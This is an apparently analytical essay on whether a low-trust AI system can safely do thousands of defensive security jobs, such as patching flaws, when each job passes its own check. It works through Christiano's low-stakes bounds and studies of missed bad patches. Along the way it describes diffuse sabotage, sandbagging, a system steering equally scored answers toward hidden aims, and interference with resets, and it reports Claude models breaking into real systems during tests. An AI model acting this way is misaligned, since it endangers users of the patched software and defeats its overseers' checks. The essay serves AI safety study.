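# Diffuse sabotage across many defensive tasks given to a low-trust AI system

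## What it means to give defensive work to an AI system that is not trusted

Diffuse sabotage is deliberate harm done through many acts, each too small to matter alone. It is part of an objection to one kind of plan for early powerful AI. Under such a plan, the AI does defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and each piece of work is checked so that nobody has to trust the AI.

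Suppose an AI system fixes 10,000 small flaws in widely used software, such as web servers, phone operating systems, and shared libraries of code that other programs use. For each flaw, the system writes a patch, which is a short change to the code. The maintainers (the people responsible for that piece of software) accept the patch only if their tests show that attackers can no longer exploit the flaw and that the program still works.

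Each fix looks safe on its own. A patch is often only a few lines long, so the maintainers can read it, run it, and reverse it if something breaks. They can also test it without considering who wrote it, because code that closes a security hole does so whether it came from a careful engineer or a hostile AI system. So the maintainers seem not to need an opinion about the system's goals.

The maintainers have tested the 10,000 patches one at a time but never together, so they can miss a problem that no single patch reveals. Suppose the system has slightly misunderstood how one common library handles memory, and the mistake affects three hundred of the patches. Each maintainer sees one patch, tests it against the flaw it was supposed to close, and accepts it. Software that banks, hospitals and phone companies all run now contains three hundred related weak spots, and no one has looked at more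 than one of them. All of this can happen without anyone intending harm, and it is harder to say how much worse the result could be if the system did intend it.

The size of the example is realistic. Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's maker, Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems. In October 2026 a team at OpenAI ran an unreleased model against the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system used by Android phones and much cloud infrastructure. The model found 948 distinct flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and it wrote a patch for each. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that security researchers review every patch before it goes to the kernel's maintainers. In OpenAI's *Patch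 the Planet*, a programme for open-source software, engineers also review findings first, then work with each project on patches and tests.

There are too few people to do all that reviewing. The security inbox of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Anthropic's disclosure programme had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 open-source projects by the end of November 2026. Of these, 629 had a confirmed patch, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Some of that gap is presumably the delay between reporting a flaw and confirming its patch. Still, the plan depends on someone testing the fixes, a step that is already under strain.

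### Defence first, and AI to build it

The wish to build defences ahead of threats extends well beyond software. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, named it d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves relative to those that help people attack, rather than speeding up or slowing down everything at once. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) sorts the defences into physical, biological, cyber and informational ones. It illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042 that dies out because buildings already filter their air and enough people put on a mask when a pocket tester alerts them.

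Two parts of d/acc are relevant to the 10,000 fixes. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", and he hopes to get it by building tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. The safety then comes from the tool, so the character of whoever holds it matters less. That is reasonable for an air filter, but the argument assumes that the tool works as described. If nobody can fully confirm that it does, the character of the builder matters again.

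The other part of d/acc is decentralization. Buterin warns that a powerful centre is often a source of risk, and he would reject a defence that gives it more power. A single AI system patching everyone's software would be defensive but extremely centralized.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They told him that half a century would be enough to build these defences, but that strong AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years beyond that. On that schedule, they argued, the world must also slow the dangerous work down. Buterin favoured legal liability first and, if that proved too weak, a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Another possible response to the short schedule is to give the defensive work to AI systems, which might finish it in a few years even if human engineers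 cannot.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from roughly the same idea. In *AI for AI safety*, he uses the title phrase for any strategy that relies centrally on future AI labour to make civilization better at handling the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), without first waiting for humans to make radical progress on it themselves. He describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI speeds up the building of still more capable AI. In the other, people have AI that they can use safely work on safeguards, and the safeguards let them use more capable AI safely. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it. Carlsmith's scope is narrower than that of Buterin, who also cares about Covid and authoritarianism, and about technology that doesn't depend on AI.

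Carlsmith thinks the most important use of such labour is research on alignment itself. He also lists ways for AI to harden the wider world, and those are the ones at issue here:

- In cybersecurity, AI could secure so much code by formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) that the baseline level of security in the world would change.
- AI could watch for other AI systems operating without permission.
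- New tools could detect and block attempts by AI to manipulate people.
- Against biological weapons, AI could help with cheap rapid diagnostics, disease surveillance, protective equipment, vaccines and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that disinfects air.
- Well-behaved AI systems could compete in the ordinary economy and so leave less easy money and influence for rogue ones, though Carlsmith doubts that this is the best place to put the effort.

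Carlsmith thinks it would be safe to ask AI systems for this work during a window he calls the "sweet spot". In this window, the best AI systems are capable enough to radically improve the world's safeguards, if people can get that work out of them, but the countermeasures in place leave them no way to disempower humanity with a non-trivial chance of success. Humanity's survival therefore does not depend on the systems' motives. Beyond this window is what he calls the "spicy zone", where AI systems could take over and people rely on them to choose not to.

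He acknowledges that the window may not exist. Systems able to help that much might already be able to take over, progress might be too fast for anyone to use the window, or people might fail to get the useful work out of the systems. If the window does exist, he thinks it is a good time to use whatever capacity the world has for slowing down. Amodei (2026) made a related present-day proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

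The second condition depends on both the model and its surroundings, so it can change as a big programme of defensive work alters those surroundings. Carlsmith points out that better countermeasures widen the sweet spot, and that AI labour can help to build them. But a system that has worked on a great many of the world's defences might also end up with options that it lacked when it started.

Some earlier writing on AI safety looked for a "pivotal act", one decisive thing that an AI system could do to put the world out of danger. Carlsmith considers this misleading, because the improvement could come from a very large assortment of undramatic actions. He suggests the phrase "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", which fits the 10,000 fixes well. But if safety can accumulate from acts too small to notice, presumably harm can too. Carlsmith counts sabotage among his core objections, along with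 failures of evaluation and dangerous options for rogue systems. His thousand cuts, however, come from a very large number of different agents, whereas one system, or many copies of it, would make all 10,000 fixes.

### Misalignment, error and sabotage

A *defensive job* is work intended to make systems or people harder to harm, such as patching a flaw or screening for a pathogen. A *programme* is all the defensive jobs that one AI system or its close copies do. Copies belong in the same programme because they share their training, which makes them much less independent of each other than they look on an organization chart.

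A system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims that differ from those its developers and users intended, whether or not it is malicious. For example, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security and to two alignment faults, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Both faults are forms of misalignment, although neither involves a plot against anyone.

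A *low-trust system* is an AI system that nobody has shown to have good intentions and that nobody relies on to have them. It may be benign, but because its operators can't show this, they rely on *per-task checks*, which are tests, proofs or reviews that they apply to the output of a single job.

A *latent flaw* is one that gets past its check and does no visible harm until someone uses or triggers it. Honest work produces plenty of them. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested two AI models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, on patching six serious flaws in real software. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. Few patches passed. Often a model closed only some of the vulnerable routes, or added a fragile guard that satisfied the tests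 without fixing the root cause. Stronger models have appeared since, and the flaws were chosen for their complexity, so the failure rate is weak evidence about 10,000 small ones. The kind of failure does carry over, since a patch for a small flaw can also pass its tests and leave the problem in place without any bad intent. The *baseline fault rate* is the share of jobs that contain a flaw when nobody intends any, and every programme has one, including those staffed by humans.

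Sabotage differs from error in being intentional. Its simplest form is *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse work than one could. A maintainer reading a single patch may be unable to tell a latent flaw that a system left on purpose from one it left by mistake. Over a whole programme, the two kinds of flaw could be distributed differently, since mistakes occur where the work is hard, while a saboteur has some choice over where to leave flaws.

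Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person turns a system to harmful ends and the system may be doing just what its user asks. Anthropic's *Security* news page lists a September 2026 report on operations in which outsiders tried to use Claude for malicious activity. The remedies also differ. According to Amodei, the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards that developers install and test, while the risk of losing control of a model depends on how they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something seems wrong. In the 10,000-fix case, the maintainers and the people who deployed the system are honest, and the doubt is about the system itself.

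Sabotage can be *concentrated*, with one act or very few doing the harm, or *diffuse*, as defined at the start. A single bad update to the software that runs a power grid would be concentrated sabotage. A defender can sensibly respond to that threat by listing the jobs where one failure would be a disaster, then keeping the low-trust system away from them or giving them the best reviewers. This achieves much less against diffuse sabotage, because no job in the programme need look dangerous enough to make the list. The boundary between the two kinds is a little blurry. If a final, visible act succeeds only because of a long run of small acts before it, it makes sense to call the whole sequence diffuse, since a defender who examined only the last act would have missed most of what happened.

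### The claim under test

Per-task checks assess the risk of one job. Whoever approves or refuses a programme needs to know its *aggregate risk*, the chance and size of harm from all the jobs together. The claim under test is that a programme can be unsafe even when each job in it is safe, which could happen in three ways.

Flaws that share a cause may occur together more often than they would by chance (*correlated flaws*), so many small weaknesses could cause failures at once. Even if every fix is perfect, the system may accumulate knowledge of the world's defences across many jobs that no single job would have given it. Wide deployment may also give the system *leverage*, meaning that it can affect people's decisions or safety because they depend on it and cannot quickly replace it.

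## Ranking the jobs one at a time, and what the ranking takes for granted

Anyone planning a programme of defensive work has to decide which jobs a low-trust system may do. One way is to use a *trust ranking*, which orders jobs by how well aligned a system must be before it may do them. Jobs that need little trust could go to an AI system now, while those that need a lot would wait until people know more about the system's aims, or would stay with humans.

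To place a job, the planner imagines that the system means harm and asks how much it could do with a single bad output. Five criteria cover most of the answer:

- How well can people check the output? A good check rarely lets a bad output through, and it works equally well whoever produced the output.
- What is the worst harm from one bad output that does get through? The same mistake matters far more in a library that encrypts bank traffic than in a hobbyist's game.
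- Can people undo it? They can withdraw a patch, but they can't un-leak a stolen medical record.
- What access does the job need? Public source code gives a system nothing that a stranger lacks. Live network logs, passwords or details of flaws that nobody has fixed yet are another matter.
- How soon would a fault show? A program that crashes in testing reveals its fault within minutes, while a weakness that only an attacker would ever trigger can go unnoticed for years.

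The five criteria interact, so adding up their scores would be a mistake. If the check is nearly perfect, the worst harm matters much less, because a bad output almost never reaches anyone. Being able to undo a change helps little if nobody notices that it needs undoing, and an early warning helps little if the damage is permanent.

Here is roughly how six defensive jobs come out, starting with the one that needs the least trust:

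| Job | How well people can check it | Worst harm from one bad output | Can people undo it? | Access needed | How soon a fault shows | Trust needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-checked proofs about code | Very well: a small program checks every step | Small: an invalid proof fails | Yes | The code and its specification | At once | Very low |
| Translating old code into a memory-safe language | Well: old and new versions can run side by side | A flaw in a widely used component | Yes, while the old version survives | The whole codebase | Days if normal behaviour changes, otherwise years | Low |
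| Finding flaws | Well for reported flaws, badly for unreported ones | A serious flaw stays open | Mostly: someone else can search again | Source code, and early knowledge of unfixed flaws | Days for a false alarm, years for an omission | Low to medium |
| Writing patches | Well against the known attack, less well against others | A flaw in a widely used program | Yes in the code, slowly on devices | Source code, and details of the flaw | Hours if a test fails, otherwise years | Medium |
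| Sorting security alerts | Badly, unless someone reopens dismissed alerts | A real break-in goes unnoticed | The decision yes, the break-in often not | Live records of a network | Days to months, or never | Medium to high |
| Designing biological countermeasures | Slowly, through laboratory work and trials | Many people rely on something harmful or useless | Often not, once people have received it | Sensitive biology, and laboratories | Months to years | High |

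These are rough judgements about typical cases, and the middle of the order is debatable. Translation ranks well because much old software is written in languages such as C, where programmers manage memory by hand and their mistakes can let attackers in. A memory-safe language such as Rust automatically prevents most of those mistakes, even when the translator is hostile. But translation changes far more code than a patch does, so a planner who worries most about the size of each change could reasonably rank it lower.

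Finding flaws is an unusual case because reviewers can check the flaws a system reports but not the ones it leaves out. According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026), Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, flagged 23,019 potential flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Independent security firms or Anthropic checked a subset of the findings. A false alarm wastes some of a reviewer's time, but if the system leaves out a flaw, the only remedy is for someone else to search the same code.

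Each cell in the table describes one output, which is the right unit for a planner who fears concentrated sabotage. To use the same ranking for a whole programme, the planner needs a further reason to think that jobs that are tolerable individually are also tolerable together. Two good candidates are that the checks are strong enough to stop bad outputs, or that people can correct the system before the bad outputs that get through do much harm in total.

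### Proofs, whoever writes them

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue for very strong checks. They argue that people can validate a mathematical proof "independent of the alignment status" of the AI system that produced it.

Their argument depends on proofs being harder to find than to check. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid one can take enormous skill, but checking one takes none. Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics, has a checker written in 300 lines of Python that can check proofs throughout mainstream mathematics in time proportional to their length. A careful person can read the whole checker, and nobody has to understand the AI system that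 found the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to software by dividing the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing a specification of what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI systems may do most of this work, but people keep control of the specification, which AI can help them write, and no AI system may write the proof-checker. They consider it quite easy to specify, for example, that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

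Testing is weaker than proof because a tester tries only some inputs, while a proof covers every input in the specification. However clever the system is, it can't get a false theorem past a correct checker. It could fail to deliver a proof, which would waste the defender's time, and a valid proof could still miss something that people forgot to specify. But a single bad output does very little harm, and the defender doesn't need to know whether it was accidental or deliberate.

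Tegmark and Omohundro also argue for requiring proof instead of settling for good evidence. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have a finite number of states, so they reason that if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find that way. This argument concerns only whether a proof exists. Finding the proof with a reasonable amount of effort and writing down the property in the first place are separate problems, and they are the hard parts of most defensive work. Nobody knows how to state formally, for example, that an alert deserves attention or that a vaccine is safe.

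So the case for very strong checks covers the top row, and part of the second if the translator also supplies a proof that the old and new programs behave alike. In the other rows, some bad outputs will get through, and the planner has to argue that this is tolerable.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a situation as *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, so that only its average behaviour over a long period matters. That period has to be much longer than the time people need to collect new data and retrain the system. This condition applies to the whole situation as well as to the individual job. For example, AI systems must be unable to seize resources or corrupt their own training before retraining can change their behaviour.

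Christiano considered low-stakes settings to isolate one research problem, that of finding a training objective that scores decisions by how good they really are. When the stakes are low, nobody has to foresee every strange situation the system might meet, because it can do badly for a while and learn from the results. Defensive work was not his example, so whether it counts as low-stakes is a separate question.

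In the formal version, T is the number of decisions the system makes, ρ (rho) is the most damage any one decision can do, and k is the delay before retraining, measured in decisions. People can train the system on everything up to decision t in time for decision t + k.

Let U(y) be the value people can expect if the system outputs y now and then behaves as an aligned system would in every later decision. The loss from a bad output is how much lower U is for that output than for a better one, and ρ is an upper limit on this loss. The definition assumes aligned behaviour later so that the loss from each decision includes only that decision's own effects.

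The aim is for the total value after T decisions to fall short of what an aligned system would have achieved by at most O(ρk√T), where O means "up to a constant multiple". Because this limit grows with the square root of T, a hundredfold increase in the number of decisions raises it only tenfold, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero.

Why would retraining deliver this? The first part of Christiano's argument shows that the whole shortfall is a sum of separate costs. Take three jobs. Write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for what an aligned system would output, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ for what the real system outputs. An aligned system would have achieved U₁(a₁), and the real one achieves U₃(b₃). Now U₁(b₁) and U₂(a₂) are equal, because both describe a world where the real system did job 1 and everything afterwards went well. U₂(b₂) and U₃(a₃) are equal for the same reason. The middle terms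 therefore cancel, and

U₁(a₁) − U₃(b₃) = [U₁(a₁) − U₁(b₁)] + [U₂(a₂) − U₂(b₂)] + [U₃(a₃) − U₃(b₃)].

Each bracket is the amount that one decision adds to the shortfall, and it is at most ρ. If people could measure the brackets exactly, they could use them as penalties in training, and the penalties would add up to the real shortfall.

The other part comes from a standard result about learning on the job. After each decision, training adjusts the system by a step of size s. If the steps are small, the system needs many jobs to get from bad behaviour to good, which adds a loss of roughly 1/s. If they are large, the system overreacts to the peculiarities of each job, which adds a loss of roughly s per job, or sT over T jobs. The total, 1/s + sT, is lowest when s = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. With 10,000 jobs, the best step is 0.01 and each of the two losses is 100.

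Suppose ρ = 1, so a bad patch can do at most one unit of harm, and T = 10,000. A system that did the worst possible thing every time would do 10,000 units of harm. If k = 50, the bound, ignoring constants, is 1 × 50 × 100 = 5,000, half of the worst case. This is a weak guarantee, but it improves with scale. Over a million jobs, the bound is 50,000, or 5% of the worst case. If k = 5,000, the bound for 10,000 jobs is 500,000 units, fifty times the most harm the system could do, so it rules nothing out.

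In general, the bound is informative only when k, the delay in jobs, is smaller than √T, where T is the total number of jobs. For 10,000 jobs, people would have to learn the results and retrain within 100 jobs. With a delay of 5,000 jobs, the programme would have to exceed 25 million jobs before the bound was any better than assuming the worst.

Part of the trouble is that Christiano's bound is loose. He works through the case k = 1 and says that longer delays are basically the same. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) reports from earlier work that the best achievable shortfall for a fixed delay is about √(kT). One method that achieves this splits the jobs among k learners who take turns, so that each has its results back before its next turn. With k = 50, each learner handles 200 jobs and falls short by about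 14 units, for a total of about 707, which is far better than 5,000. With k = 5,000, the shortfall is about 7,070 units out of 10,000, and better training would not improve the guarantee, because this is a limit on what any method can guarantee in the worst case.

All of these results assume that the loss is convex, which roughly means that it has a single valley, so a learner who always steps downhill ends up at the bottom. A neural network's loss is not convex. Christiano replies that imperfect training would also hold back the aligned system used for comparison, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training can find. He calls this reasoning heuristic and would revise it if experiments contradicted it. It seems a reasonable bet. For defensive work, a more important assumption is that people can measure the loss from each decision. Christiano grants that they can't do this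 exactly, partly because the relevant facts about some decisions take years to emerge.

### How well defensive work fits

Alert sorting is the clearest example of a missing measurement. If the system dismisses an alert and nobody reopens it, nobody learns whether the dismissal was right, and there is no data for retraining. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, study learners who never directly see their losses. One of their examples is a spam filter that gets no information back whether it labels a message "spam" or "not spam". In this game, which they class as "hopeless", the shortfall grows in direct proportion to the number of messages, however good the learning method is.

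They then give the filter a third option, "don't know", which carries a penalty but reveals what the message was. This makes learning possible again. If the penalty is at most half that for a wrong label, the shortfall grows roughly as √T. If it is higher, the shortfall grows as T to the power of two thirds, which for 10,000 messages means about 464 instead of 100, again ignoring constants. In alert sorting, a defender can likewise make learning possible by paying analysts to reopen some of the dismissed alerts.

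Patches are harder, because another check may not reveal the fault. A latent flaw has by definition passed its check. If people retrain the system on test results, a patch with a latent flaw earns the same reward as a sound one, and training will, if anything, strengthen whatever habit produced the flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this in its bound. The paper uses Christiano's setting to sketch a safety argument for AI that does research inside an AI company and is trained through *debate*, where two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge. Its version of the bound, O(ρk√T + ρε′T), adds the term ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of cases that the system still gets wrong after it has learned to do well by the training signal.

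The extra term has no square root, so it grows in proportion to the number of jobs. Suppose ε′ is 2%, with ρ = 1 and k = 50 as before. Over 10,000 jobs, the new term adds only 200 units to the 5,000, but after about six million jobs it is the larger of the two. Reducing it takes a better signal. More retraining doesn't help, since the system is already doing what the signal rewards.

Many different patches may fix a flaw correctly, and even an error-free reward for correctness scores them all the same. In *Unexploitable search* (2025), Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute point out that a misaligned system could choose among such equally good answers to pursue an aim across many jobs, while each output scores well. They propose a training game that would push the system to choose among them at random. In the discussion under the proposal, a critic doubted that this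 would make bad answers rare and preferred to train the system to stay close to what a careful human would have written. Neither side claims to have settled the matter. For a planner, this means that a high score on every job doesn't rule out a pattern across jobs that nobody scored.

Delay is easier to quantify. Suppose a programme produces 10,000 patches a year, or about 27 a day. With k = 50, people learn how a patch turned out, and retrain, in just under two days. That is realistic when a patch fails a test, but security flaws that get past the tests have historically lasted much longer. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated that flaws in open-source software survive for about four years on average before someone fixes them, with averages of about two years for the Chromium browser and seven for OpenSSL. At 27 patches a day,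 four years is a delay of 40,000 jobs. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so with a four-year average only about 12% of flaws would be found within six months.

*Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that flaws lasted an average of between 847 and 1,473 days in different collections of open-source packages, and that the overall average rose by about 85% over the years it covers. Both sets of figures are presumably too low in one respect, since they leave out flaws that nobody has found.

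They may also be out of date, because AI systems now find flaws much faster. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly the first month. If defenders searched the programme's own recent patches this way, k might fall from years to weeks. But Anthropic adds that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch what AI finds. Retraining needs verified results, so the new delay would depend on how long findings wait for people to verify them.

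A few very slow results need not ruin the guarantee. Ryabchenko and colleagues show that a learner can set aside the jobs with extreme delays, count each as a full loss, and keep a good bound on the others. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 jobs give no useful feedback in time and the other 9,500 have a delay of 50. The shortfall is then about 500 + √(9,500 × 50) + √10,000, or roughly 1,300 units. This is probably the most encouraging result in the theory for someone running such a programme. But it assumes that the delays are fixed before the learner starts. A low-trust system may break that assumption, because its own choices can affect how many of its faults stay hidden, and which ones.

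So far the harm from one job has stayed at ρ = 1, but that number is also less certain than it looks, because losses from separate jobs may not simply add up. Suppose that 300 related flaws in widely used software would together allow a disaster with a loss of 10,000 units, and that any smaller number would do almost nothing. Christiano's sum still gives the right total, but it assigns nearly all of the loss to the 300th flaw. The definition assumes good behaviour after each decision, so each of the first 299 flaws counts for almost nothing. A planner who estimates ρ by looking at one patch in otherwise healthy software will get 1 or less. The correct value is the largest loss that any one decision could cause in any state the programme might reach, and nobody can determine that from a single patch.

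Buhl and colleagues try to stop errors from building up like this. Their AI researcher works in a sealed data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. People then reset the data centre. They say that the argument works only if each run is isolated, because otherwise the errors needed for serious sabotage could accumulate across runs. They also concede that a system might interfere with the reset, and that runs might coordinate without communicating because they all use the same underlying system. A patching programme has no reset, because its patches are meant to stay in the software.

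Irreversible harm affects ρ more directly. Since ρ is a maximum, one job that could do permanent damage sets its value for the whole programme. If 9,999 jobs can each do one unit of damage and the last can do 1,000, the bound must use ρ = 1,000. This is a good argument for a trust ranking, because removing that one job brings ρ back down to 1. The ranking can't help when the risk of irreversible harm is spread thinly over all the jobs.

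Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) analyse that case in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They score each round by the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe, so the score for the whole sequence is a product rather than a sum. Suppose retraining brings the average shortfall down to 1/√T, which is 1 in 100 for 10,000 jobs. If the shortfall consists of small losses, the programme loses 100 units out of a possible 10,000 and is a success. If it is a 1% chance of catastrophe on each job, the chance of getting through all 10,000 is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, which is effectively zero. A 99% chance of finishing safely would require an average risk per job of about one in a million.

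Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error. For a learner whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe, they want the total shortfall to shrink towards zero as T grows, rather than just grow more slowly than T. Both papers achieve this by letting the learner ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and they prove that under certain conditions it needs to ask less and less often. In those proofs, the learner asks because it was designed to. A planner can't rely on a low-trust system to ask, so people, or another tool they trust, would have to identify the unfamiliar jobs.

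Christiano warned that low stakes don't guarantee safety. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, which would prevent an AI system from taking over in one sudden move. But if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, he wrote, the situation can still deteriorate in a thousand small pieces, because retraining corrects only what somebody can recognize as wrong. His warning also applies to patching, although each of his small pieces is beyond human understanding, whereas a maintainer can usually understand a single patch but nobody reads the whole set.

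## Finding out how much a passed check proves

If a maintainer's tests accept 70 of every 100 bad patches, the tests' *miss rate*, the share of bad outputs a check lets through, is 70%. A planner needs this number for every kind of check because it determines how many latent flaws a programme will leave behind.

Most studies report something else, the share of accepted patches that turn out to be bad. Take a miss rate of 70% again, and assume that the tests accept every good patch. If 40 patches in 100 are bad, the tests accept 28 bad ones and 60 good ones, so 32% of the accepted patches are bad. If only 2 in 100 are bad, that share drops to 1.4%, although the tests are exactly the same. In symbols, let f be the share of patches that are bad before the check, m the miss rate, and a the share of good patches that the check accepts. Then

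share of accepted patches that are bad = fm ÷ (fm + (1 − f)a).

Researchers tend to study difficult flaws, where f is high, so their results can make accepted patches look worse than they would be in a programme of easy fixes. The miss rate is more likely to carry over, but it only measures how often checks miss honest mistakes. A saboteur can choose where to leave flaws, so a defender should treat any measured miss rate as a minimum.

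### Machine-checked proof

Machine-checked proof is the strongest check, and it works no matter who wrote the program, as Tegmark and Omohundro argued. But a proof covers only the properties in the specification, and it holds only if its assumptions about the network, the operating system and the verification software are true.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in those gaps. It covered three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which all keep data consistent across several computers. The team read the code and specifications, disrupted the network and file system to see how the programs responded, and checked each program for bugs found in the others.

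The team found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The team found none in the protocols, which the proofs covered, although it searched for more than eight months and looked there specifically. Mature programs without proofs had many protocol bugs, so the proofs were clearly effective at preventing them.

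The shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions. Verdi's code relied on a user's request arriving in one piece, and the server crashed when only part of one arrived. Chapar's code relied on the network never repeating a message. When a message arrived twice, an old value could overwrite a newer one, and a user could see a reply without the request that prompted it. Two of the tool bugs were worse in principle, because they could make IronFleet's verifier accept an incorrect program.

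An invalid proof fails immediately, but a false assumption about the network does no harm until the network violates it, which might take years. The weak spots were easy to locate. The code at the edges of the proof was typically a few hundred lines long, and the team could detect 13 of the 16 bugs by running a testing toolkit on it. A miss rate can't be calculated from the study because nobody knows how many bugs the proofs prevented.

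Specifications take a lot of work to write, so anyone proving thousands of fixes will want an AI system to write them. The same system might then write both the code and the specification it is checked against. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that ordinary verification tools are little help in catching a wrong specification, because they compare a program with its specification and have no access to what people wanted.

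*Spec-Harness* (2026) measured how large the gap can be by testing whether 14,934 specifications that a verifier had already accepted would also rule out wrong results. Some came from classical tools and some from prompted language models. About 25.7% were useless, either because they placed no requirement on the program's result, so any program would satisfy them, or because the tool had altered the code. Many of the others accepted wrong outputs as well as right ones. In its best configuration, a tool called SpecGen produced an accepted specification for 68% of the tasks, but only 44% of the tasks had one that passed at least three quarters of the further checks. Houdini, a tool that keeps any statement the verifier can't refute, produced accepted specifications for 94% of one set of tasks but met the higher standard on only 2%.

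*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports a more worrying failure. It had models write specifications for programs that contained mistakes, and only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was both valid and true to the original requirement. Usually the faulty program then failed verification, which at least alerts people to a problem. Less often, it passed, and this happened more because the specification described the mistake as intended behaviour than because it was too vague. When a specification describes the mistake as intended, a defender gets a valid proof that the program contains the flaw and would probably read it as proof that the program is safe.

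People can test a specification much as they test code, by running it against examples where they know the right answer. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a benchmark, Verus-SpecGym, in which this method caught errors that an AI judge missed. A person still needs to read the specification, but the test results give that person stronger evidence than a model's assessment does.

### Automated tests

Tests cover only the inputs somebody tried, and *DeepDiff* (2026) observes that a project's existing tests may never run the lines a patch changed. A fault in those lines then stays hidden until a user or an attacker supplies an input that triggers it.

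Some of the best evidence on how often bad patches pass comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven automated systems spent about 143 hours finding and fixing flaws in real open-source software. The organizers had planted most of the 63 flaws that counted, modelling them on historical ones. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the results and also gave the same 63 flaws to two simpler patching agents in the laboratory, with a working attack and a crash report for each. A patch had to build, stop the attack and pass the functional tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that had passed.

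For Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, 20 of the 53 passing patches (38%) were wrong. For MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent from the winning team's system, 26 of 57 (46%) were wrong. Some of these patches hid a symptom, for example by limiting how many times an endless loop could run instead of fixing the cause. Others closed only one of several routes to the flaw or introduced a new bug. One stopped an image library from crashing but made the colours at the edges of pictures slightly wrong, and no test checked for this.

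The counts also give a rough miss rate for the automatic checks. Claude Code produced a correct patch for 33 of the 63 flaws, a wrong patch that passed for 20, and no passing patch for 10. The checks therefore let through 20 of its 30 failures, or 67%. For MultiRetrieval, they let through 26 of 32, or 81%. The winning team's account, *ATLANTIS* (2025), suggests an even higher rate. Its system had patches that passed internal tests for 42 of the 43 flaws it found, but the organizers credited only 31 after inspecting them by hand, so 11 of its 12 failures had passed. Rates this high partly reflect repeated attempts. Each laboratory agent could write up to nine patches for a flaw, and a pass proves much less when an agent can keep trying until it gets one.

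More demanding checks helped. The more accurate teams tried several different attacks on each patch, ran the patched program on many unusual inputs, or had a model criticize the fix. According to Zhang and colleagues, 16% of the winning team's submitted patches and 21% of the runner-up's were wrong. The winner's share is 26% when counted by flaw, as in *ATLANTIS*. Two other teams got 68% and 77% of theirs wrong, mostly because they submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges.

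All of these systems used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer models have the same problem. *PatchBench* (2026) tested whether patched programs still behaved properly on harmless inputs, and on average 63.4% of patches passed. Without the check on program output, the apparent success rate would have been 11.3 percentage points higher for an agent running on GPT-5 and 9.4 points higher for the same agent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model several versions newer.

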